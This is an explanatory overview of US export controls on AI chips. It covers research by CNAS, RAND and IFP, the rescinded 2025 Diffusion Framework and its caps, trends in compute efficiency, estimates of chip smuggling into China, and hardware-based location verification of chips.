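# CNAS, RAND and the Institute for Progress on AI Chip Controls and Access for Other Countries

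## Why these groups focus on chips

The United States restricts exports of the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The first rules targeted China. Later rules covered dozens of countries that the United States treats as partners or would like to, so US officials had to decide how much computing power to let those countries have. Three research organizations have supplied much of the thinking on that decision. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a national security think tank in Washington. RAND is a far older and larger nonprofit that has long done research for the US government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), founded in 2022, works on science and innovation policy.

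A small group of people writes these papers. Lennart Heim, a computer engineer by training, led RAND's team on compute, the computing power that data-center chips supply for training and running AI models. He worked at RAND from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, and is now an independent researcher in Washington. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, previously worked in the Australian prime minister's department. Her *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) is about supplying partner countries with compute while keeping the largest clusters in the United States. Tim Fist has worked at both CNAS and IFP. Egan and Heim co-wrote a 2023 paper on the checks that cloud companies should run on their biggest customers, and Heim commented on drafts of Egan's 2025 report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, has co-published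 some of the chip research.

Because the groups overlap this much, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be. Egan also discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of research on the risks of advanced AI. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so a "CNAS proposal" is, strictly speaking, only from the people who signed it.

A data center full of advanced chips can answer queries for banks and hospitals one month and train a new model the next. Its owner can also pass the chips on, or rent them out, to a Chinese company. A Carnegie Endowment overview of the debate, published in December 2024 and based on dozens of interviews, lists other dangers. A host government with physical access to a data center could steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, or could seize the site if it thought a breakthrough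 was near. Refusing to sell is also risky because buyers may turn to Chinese suppliers and help fund a rival industry. US controls on commercial satellites may have had that effect.

How people weigh these dangers depends heavily on how soon they expect AI to transform economies and armies. People who expect this within a few years will accept large commercial losses for a short lead in AI, while those who expect gradual adoption over decades focus mostly on those losses. The proposals from CNAS, RAND and IFP fall between these positions.

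### Chips as the control point

AI developers need algorithms and data as well as compute, and a government could in principle try to control any of these. Egan favors controlling chips because the other inputs are too easy to copy. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance. Many observers believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's outputs (a technique called distillation) or perhaps just through conversations at Silicon Valley parties, neither of which customs officers can stop.

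Chips are physical objects, so an exporter can count them and an export license can specify a quantity and a destination. They also come from very few companies. By Egan's figures for 2025, Nvidia held about 90 percent of the market for data center AI processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips for US firms. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print those chips. A government with influence over these three companies can influence nearly the whole supply. That influence may not last. China has put close to $100 billion into its own chip industry through a state fund, and each buyer Washington turns away could become a customer of that industry.

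The controls target data center chips for AI, though people often misunderstand this. In the recorded conversation *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim points out that the chips in tanks and rockets are fairly simple, closer to the one in a washing machine.

A more recent case shows how awkward it is to control models directly. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in the online journal Lawfare, call this the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. They argue that export controls of any kind, including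 those on chips, will fail to stop the spread of frontier AI, and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home.

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China with connections slow enough to stay within the rule. In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. It also extended license requirements to several dozen more countries, including the Gulf states, largely because chips sold there could end up in China. More controls followed, including the short-lived Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which capped chip exports to most of the world. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place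 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the latest step, an interim rule of November 2026 that restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and adds a license requirement for five more countries.

### Frontier and subfrontier compute

Any plan to give partners limited access to chips must define which compute they may have. Frontier compute means clusters large enough to train the most capable models of the day. Subfrontier compute is enough to run and adapt good models, but too little to train the most capable ones. For a sense of scale, Egan cites an estimate that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 6.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia processors.

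According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a cluster that matches the world's largest today would be a fifth the size of the largest after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. If an official defines "subfrontier" as a fixed number of chips, a cluster of that size therefore becomes less threatening each year relative to the leaders.

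The main limit on any chip control is that the same cluster becomes more capable in absolute terms every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. According to Egan, the compute needed halves about every eight months, which matches a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train today, an equally capable one will take 100 × 2^(−t/8) units after t months, or about 35 after one year and about 4 after three.

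In a newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a faster decline in the compute needed for a fixed capability, by a factor of about six each year. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then modeled capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

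| Time from now | Compute needed, halving every eight months (Egan) | Compute needed, falling sixfold a year (Ho and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 |
| One year | 35 | 17 |
| Two years | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Three years | 4.4 | 0.5 |

The figures in the right-hand column deserve much less confidence than their decimals suggest. The estimate of k is based on only three model families, whose individual results range from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. Llama 3.1, the newest family, gives about twentyfold by itself. The researchers are suspicious of that result but have no strong reason to discard it.

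Researchers also disagree about who gets the savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. If this is right, a country with a modest cluster will see its costs fall more slowly than the headline rate, and chip controls will hold for longer than the table implies.

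Evidence from 2026 suggests that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict unseen code. The error measure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This does not give a new halving time, because better prediction can come from more compute as well as from better methods. Still, anyone who plans around a halving time of eight months should probably treat it as the slow end of the range.

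### Why the largest owners stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the standard reply to the objection that guarding the largest clusters is pointless when a given capability gets cheaper so fast. Heim co-wrote it while at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. The paper tracks the cost of a capability in money, which falls as algorithms and chips improve. Better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, and the processors used for machine learning have doubled in performance per dollar about every two years. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability to roughly a quarter each year. In an early example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

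Falling costs have two effects in their model. More actors can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and each actor can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The same improvement causes both, so a discovery that lets a small developer match last year's best result usually lets the largest developer set a new one.

Suppose a partner country has 10 units of compute and the leading American company has 100. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, the country can train a model as good as the company's current best after about 27 months. By then, if the company still has only 100 units, it has ten times as much compute as the country and the same improved methods. If its compute has grown fivefold a year, it has about 350 times as much. This is why Pilz and colleagues expect the largest compute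 owners to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Some abilities appear only above a certain level of performance, which for a while only those owners can reach.

The argument explicitly assumes that everyone has equal access to better methods, that spending stays constant, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which widens the gap. Publishing a model's weights immediately closes the gap for that model, because anyone can then run a copy without paying to train it.

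The lead also loses value if more performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognizing handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and left the leaders nothing to gain. In a brief, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Initiative on the Digital Economy, MIT IDE (2026), go much further, arguing that each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement, so "meek" models trained on modest budgets will approach the best ones. Policies that restrict access to large amounts of compute would then lose their purpose.

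How much this matters depends on what the controls are for. In military or commercial rivalry, the advantage often comes from being better than the opponent, and even a small lead can matter a lot. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon only needs to reach a certain level of capability, and the existence of better models elsewhere does little to reduce the danger. Chip controls are therefore much more effective for staying ahead of rivals than for preventing this kind of misuse.

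### How long denial can last

Tobias Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), a newer RAND framework, addresses the second purpose. It models actors who compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The number that governments will tolerate does not rise by as much, so enforcement has to stop the rest. A control can therefore become weaker and more expensive to maintain even if the rule does not change.

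The framework is simplified, and in it the length of denial depends on how fast costs fall and how much of an enforcement burden a government can sustain. Using the halving times above, a control that makes a capability ten times as expensive delays an actor with a fixed budget by roughly 27 months if costs halve every eight months, and by roughly 15 months if they fall sixfold a year. Making the capability twenty times as expensive instead adds only eight months in the slower case and less than five in the faster one.

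According to Sytsma, failure requires three conditions at once, and policy can influence two of them. Governments can extend the window by choosing enforcement methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors to watch grows. Inspecting every data center in person would scale poorly, and an automatic check on every chip would do better if someone can make it work.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, draws a harsher conclusion from the same downward trend. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that limits on access may have a place but rejects them as the main way to manage misuse for more than a couple of years. Her disagreement with Sytsma is limited, since he also wants governments to use the time they gain to build defenses, especially around the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into actual harm. For biological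 weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

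## Caps and company approvals in the Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), the most ambitious US attempt yet to decide how much compute other countries may have. The rule required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but many exceptions freed most sales from that requirement. A day later, RAND published Heim's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), which attributes to BIS three aims that seem to conflict: keeping the United States and its partners ahead in AI, managing the security risks, and letting useful technology spread. BIS tried to reconcile them by controlling who holds large numbers of chips, and where, while leaving access to AI services almost untouched.

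### Three tiers and four ways to buy

BIS put the United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, in a top tier whose companies could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier, 23 countries under US arms embargoes plus Macau, stayed closed to chip sales. Those counts come from *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The middle tier held all other countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025). Of these, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had needed a license for each shipment since October 2023, while Switzerland and Poland had needed none and now faced a cap.

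BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A buyer in the middle tier could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. These chips did not count against any national limit.

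Larger orders counted toward a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. That is equal to about 50,000 H100s for a whole country over three years, a quarter of the number in the cluster that xAI used for Grok 4. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a government could as much as double its cap by aligning its own chip controls with Washington's. Chips below the BIS control threshold, such as Nvidia's H20, did not count toward the cap. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so the cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them.

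A company that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user, which BIS approves in advance instead of licensing each shipment. National status was open to companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier, and let each build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth of compute in one country by the end of 2027. Universal status was open only to companies based in the top tier. A single approval covered their data centers in both the top and middle tiers, with limits on how they divided their compute between countries. Companies with either status had to meet security standards.

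| Route into a middle-tier country | Who could use it | Limit, in H100s | Counted against the national cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any eligible buyer | About 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| Ordinary license | Any eligible buyer | About 50,000 for the country, 2025–2027 | Yes |
| National validated end user | Approved companies based outside the bottom tier | About 320,000 per company by the end of 2027 | No |
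| Universal validated end user | Approved companies based in the top tier | 7 percent of the company's own compute | No |

### A cloud company with one million chips

Suppose an American cloud company with universal status owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside the top tier, and at most 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, which is 40 percent more than the national cap.

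None of those 70,000 chips would have counted toward the cap, because BIS set the limits for universal validated end users as shares of each company's own compute. Three companies of this size could have put 210,000 chips in the same country, and other buyers there would still have had the full cap of 50,000.

The percentages also tied the company's growth abroad to its growth in the United States. Once it had reached its 7 percent limit in a country, it had to add 100,000 chips worldwide to add 7,000 more there. If exactly half its compute was in the United States, 50,000 of the new chips had to go to the United States. A partner could thus host a very large data center, but only if the American owner kept building even more elsewhere.

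Each company could place at most 7 percent of its total chips in any one middle-tier country, so larger companies could place more. A company with 200,000 chips could place only 14,000 in each country. A company needed about 714,000 chips for its limit to match the national cap.

### Controls on model weights

Keeping chips in trusted hands does little good if someone can copy a finished model out of the data center. BIS therefore also required licenses to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. In January 2025 Heim knew of no public model above that threshold, but six months later Grok 4 used about six times that amount of compute.

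The weight controls also covered models trained abroad on US-controlled chips. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that this gave developers in middle-tier countries an incentive to publish their weights, because doing so let them escape the control. Anyone, including a Chinese company, could then download the weights.

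### What Heim explains and what he endorses

In his RAND paper, Heim mostly explains what BIS was trying to do. He describes the framework as using compute to shape how AI spreads, with companies from the top tier as the main suppliers. His own opinions are easier to find in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare podcast recorded two days after the rule came out.

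There he traces the rule to two gaps in the older controls: smuggling through neighboring countries and remote use of chips by Chinese companies. A 2024 deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, had shown how awkward it was to handle such risks one license at a time. US officials negotiated its conditions in private and would have had to do so again for the next Gulf data center. Under the framework, companies could at least read the conditions in advance.

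Heim approves of that openness. He also thinks it is in the US interest for Microsoft, rather than a local company, to own a data center in the UAE, though he admits the host country then gets computing power without authority over the chips. He is more guarded about the framework as a whole. He calls it one way of dealing with smuggling and remote access, and says somebody should check every six months or every year whether BIS had struck the right balance.

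Heim also thought the top tier was too rigid, and he noted that BIS had not said what a country must do to join it. Small cloud providers would find the security requirements harder to meet than Microsoft or Google, which already satisfied most of them. And because moving a chip within the United States is not an export, the rule imposed no security standards on American data centers, where companies train and run most of the leading models. This last gap is serious for the theft of model weights because, as Heim points out, thieves usually get in over a network, so the country where the weights are stored makes little difference.

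The framework was also weaker on remote access than its rationale suggests. Heim says it governed who used compute remotely "only a tiny bit". Its main protection was indirect, because US officials could more easily put conditions on a data center if an American company owned it. How well that company checked its customers would have determined whether a Chinese customer could rent the chips through an intermediary.

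### Would buyers have turned to China?

Brookings argued that the limits would reduce demand for American chips and push countries to build computing systems without them. People who raise this concern usually worry that Chinese companies would supply those countries instead.

Heim replied that in early 2025 Chinese companies had few competitive chips to offer. He estimated that Huawei's best chip on the market was at least four years behind Nvidia's. Its software was also worse, and China could not make enough of the chips. In a database of about 800 AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI, about 250 had their hardware listed, and Heim found that only two of those had used Huawei's chips. A colleague who surveyed data centers around the world found few with Chinese chips.

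This is good evidence that China was not yet a serious exporter, but weaker evidence of what buyers would have done under a cap. Until then, most of them could buy Nvidia chips without restriction and had no reason to consider Huawei. A country that expected to hit its limit in 2027 might well have started looking for alternatives earlier, even if they were worse than Nvidia's chips.

Harithas expects middle-tier countries to respond gradually rather than rebel. They might reduce their dependence on the United States, or form a bloc that follows neither Washington nor Beijing. Egan doubts that many would pay for this. She points to critical minerals, where the United States and its partners have complained for eight or nine years about depending on China but have diversified very little. The chip supply chain is even narrower and harder to copy. But she worries that the rule would damage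 trust in American technology in other areas, where buyers have more choice.

Countries could also get around the cap by downloading open models, but they would still need chips to run them. Heim notes that newer reasoning models can use enormous amounts of compute after training. Developers seeking the top score on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark spent more than $20,000 on compute for a single task. Much of the demand for chips that the cap would have constrained therefore remains even with open models.

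IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* cites the leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba in support of the controls, since they have acknowledged that export controls are holding their companies back. This evidence supports the direct restrictions on China, but it supports a cap on Switzerland only to the extent that chips sold there would otherwise have reached Chinese users.

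### Who gained from the exceptions

Rhodium Group notes that a middle-tier country could get around its cap by working with an approved cloud company. Heim thinks the policy was meant to work this way, sending growth through companies that the US government trusts. It would have been a large loophole if BIS had wanted to limit the amount of compute in each country. A government that wanted its own national computing capacity would still have seen a foreign company build more than the country itself could buy.

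SemiAnalysis describes the framework as a gift to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Oracle, a smaller American cloud company, was among its loudest opponents. The 7 percent rule explains much of this. A very large company can spread its data centers over many countries and stay under the limit in each, while a smaller one that concentrates on a single country reaches the limit early. Heim largely concedes this, calling the rule a "fantastic deal" for Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, said he was confident of complying. Heim suspected that the industry protested so loudly partly because an incoming administration might change the rule. He may be right about the timing, but that does not make the complaint less valid.

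Under the small-order exception, thirty buyers in one country could each import the annual maximum of 1,700 chips, for a total of 51,000 in a single year, more than the national cap allowed in three. Some of those buyers could be shell companies, and BIS would have had to investigate them. Egan noted that BIS was reportedly short of money and already struggling to keep up with its existing work. In an April statement, CNAS (2025) endorsed the framework's security aims but urged officials to match any revision to what they could enforce.

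### Objections from allied governments

The loudest diplomatic complaint came from Europe. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier and 17 were not, so the rule cut across a single market in which goods are supposed to move freely. Poland, a NATO member, protested at its place in the middle tier. Israel and India, both close security partners of the United States, were there too. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) saw a division into haves and have-nots, and compared the cap of 50,000 chips for a country with the 100,000 in a single xAI data center. (It names the chip as Nvidia's older A100. The cap would have allowed about 158,000 of those.)

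Heim replied that most countries had never planned a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs billions of dollars, so things would continue as before for them. Egan agreed that the rule would have little practical effect on most countries in the short term, and thought it would speed up many sales. But she said it matters how a country feels when it reads in a public document that Washington trusts it less. Governments that control a supply chain do make such decisions about other countries, she said, but normally in private.

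Her point seems right despite the arithmetic, which also doesn't explain why Poland should rank below Spain. Heim mentioned domestic export controls and security guarantees as possible criteria, but said he could not speak for how BIS drew up the list. Egan expected countries to move between the tiers through bilateral bargaining, especially under a Trump administration that liked deals. Rhodium Group, like Heim, noted that the rule itself gave countries outside the top tier no route into it.

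### Rescission and the rules that replaced it

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. Its reasons included the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The caps never constrained anyone, so nobody knows whether they would have pushed buyers toward Huawei or only toward Microsoft.

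Rescission returned the former middle tier to the rules of October 2023. The Gulf states and several dozen other countries again needed licenses for advanced chips, while Poland and Switzerland could again buy them without one. The interim rule of November 2026 then extended the license requirement to five more countries. The country caps, the 7 percent limit and the published conditions that Heim liked are gone, and governments again negotiate large sales to the Gulf. The general control on model weights is also gone, and BIS used a separate order to restrict access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

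Congress is now close to writing some chip controls into law. House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. Politico called this "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Support had grown in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

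The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The US government currently decides case by case whether to allow sales of the H200, which is one generation older, to China. The act would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other sales of advanced chips.

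The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the bill would put more pressure on the Netherlands, a top-tier country under the old framework, than on most middle-tier countries. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track exported chips.

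None of this was law as of December 4. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defense bill by October. Leaders expected to release the final text within days, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but a chip measure can still be dropped before the bill passes. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act.

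As Faisal describes them, the bills contain no caps for friendly countries. They would affect the former middle tier mainly through the AI Overwatch Act's remote access provision, which is aimed at Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips in overseas data centers. Data centers could therefore lose their Chinese customers even in countries with no limit on chip imports.

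## Chips that can prove where they are

A cap or a license governs only the first sale of a chip. Tao Burga, a technology fellow at IFP, told the online magazine AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where the chip ends up after that (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). If buyers in Malaysia or the UAE can pass chips on to China unnoticed, US officials have reason to treat every buyer there as a risk. Researchers at CNAS and IFP therefore want chips that can show where they are, partly to catch smugglers and partly so that honest buyers face fewer restrictions.

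### How many chips reach China

The main estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That median is nearly three times what the Diffusion Framework's national cap would have let a middle-tier country import over three years.

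Their evidence of smuggling combines news reports with inference. China has a long record of smuggling controlled US technology, and its AI developers badly want Nvidia chips. Of 22 notable models developed only in China for which the hardware is known, just two used Chinese chips. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million.

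Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

The estimate of 140,000 comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times and records the spread of results. The simulation models two routes into China. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from chip companies or server makers, and re-export part of them. Inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders come from real cases where possible. The estimate therefore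 extrapolates from the cases that journalists happened to find, and nobody knows what share of the total those cases are.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, but the estimates range from 1 to 40 percent. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a negligible to a major source of compute for Chinese AI.

Later evidence has made the problem look bigger but has not narrowed the range. In 2026 US prosecutors brought a case involving $2.5 billion, more than six times the value of the Singapore case. *Tracking AI Chips*, published that September by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats it as indisputable that chips are being diverted to China, though the exact volume is unknown.

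Grunewald and Fist make six recommendations. Chip companies and their distributors should vet buyers more carefully, and BIS should require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or resold. Intelligence agencies should collect information on smuggling and share it with BIS. Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators for a share of the penalty. It should also raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House requested. (Smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.) Finally, chip designers should add software that lets an owner prove a chip is outside China. BIS could then tell which chips had gone missing and trace them to the exporter and the buyers who had handled them.

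### Security features inside the chip

CNAS researchers had started with a more ambitious idea. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required it, the chip had a current operating license. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, much as software companies do with product keys, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its license ran out.

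Many of the necessary parts already exist. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorized apps, Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and Nvidia and AMD chips have many of the same features. But companies designed these features mostly for owners who want the protection, and it is much harder to stop an owner who wants to defeat them and has physical access to the chip.

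Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. They suggested starting with an early version of the operating license, delivered as a firmware update to chips bound for risky destinations. The next generation of chips would show whether anyone had tampered with them, which is enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, and fully tamper-proof chips would come last.

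To get companies to do this work, they proposed "advance export market commitments". Governments have used similar commitments for vaccines, guaranteeing a market for a product before anyone has developed it. For chips, the Commerce Department would promise better access to foreign markets, rather than purchases, to companies that built specified security features. For example, it could ease licenses for lower-risk customers in China or agree not to extend controls to more countries.

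RAND, which also held an expert workshop on the subject, published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, also in January 2024. Its subtitle describes a similar bargain, in which technical solutions would exempt chips from BIS's export classifications. The paper introduced the term "hardware-enabled mechanism", according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a primer for policymakers by Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. Kulp later co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which covers location verification and licensing in more depth.

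The CNAS primer splits the general idea into separate mechanisms, which a government could adopt one at a time.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Trusted servers time the chip's replies | Unnoticed resale to a prohibited country |
| Bandwidth limit | The chip exchanges data at high speed with only a set number of others | Frontier training on exported or smuggled chips |
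| Offline licensing | The chip needs a license that expires with time or use | Continued use of smuggled chips |
| Metering | The chip records measures such as operations and power use | Large training runs that nobody reports |

The bandwidth limit comes closest to separating frontier from subfrontier compute. Under it, a partner country could own thousands of fast chips and run models on all of them, but could not join them into one large training cluster. The exporter could also adjust the limit after the sale, unlike BIS's 2022 limit on connection speed, which was fixed in the rule.

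Fist, Burga and Chilukuri think country-level location verification is ready to use now and want more research on the other mechanisms. They do not advocate a remote shutdown switch, and they cite the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a built-in back door, as an example to avoid. Their caution about the other mechanisms still looks right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by function and feasibility, and noted that engineers had barely examined most of what policy papers rely on.

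### Timing a chip's reply

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne set out the standard method in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the challenge is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.

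Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. They have to go there and back, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is no more than 100 × *t* km away. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 km of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply and could not pass as a chip in Singapore. Even if signals traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could be at most 1,500 km away.

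A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away, because internet traffic takes detours. Brass and Aarne found that data took about 356 milliseconds on average to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than from Seoul to Bratislava and back, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

The paper's example uses a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 km of the landmark, which rules out China. A chip in Shanghai has a delay of 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be anywhere within 4,848 km, an area that includes all of Japan as well as Shanghai. The longer delay is therefore a reason to investigate, but an honest owner in Japan with a bad connection could produce it too.

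Brass and Aarne think several dozen landmarks would cover the world, with more of them near China and Russia, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They tentatively estimate that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 up front, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year. At those prices, fifty servers would cost at most $150,000 up front and $325,000 a year, which would keep the first two years under $1 million. These figures don't include the cost of investigators, who would have to follow up every suspicious result. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

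GPS would be far more precise, but it is easy to fake, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that its signals are too weak to get through data center walls. Chip engineers have also proposed that neighboring machines check on one another. An engineer explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that a smuggler would then have to move the whole group together.

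Timing is too coarse to show which data center a chip is in. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 km apart, so a chip could move from an approved buyer in one to an unapproved buyer in the other without failing the test. Timing also can't be used to tell who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia over the internet, they would still pass the test because they hadn't moved.

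### Evasion and inspection

The easiest way to evade the check is to take the chips offline, but their failure to report at least gives BIS a list of chips to look for. Faking a location is harder because it requires stealing secret keys, manipulating the timing or compromising the landmark servers. Burga doubts that anyone but a state could do this for thousands of chips. Brass and Aarne are less confident in the system and expect that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around it. They compare it to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

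Sending an inspector avoids most of these technical problems. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide from IAPS, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but too labor-intensive for routine use. Video tours are cheaper, but an owner can stage them or generate the footage with AI.

A visit also shows only where the chips are that day. The smuggler of the 2,400 chips set up a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A monthly timing check would probably have revealed the move, but it would have missed any chips that went to China straight from a warehouse, because the check only works once a chip is installed and connected.

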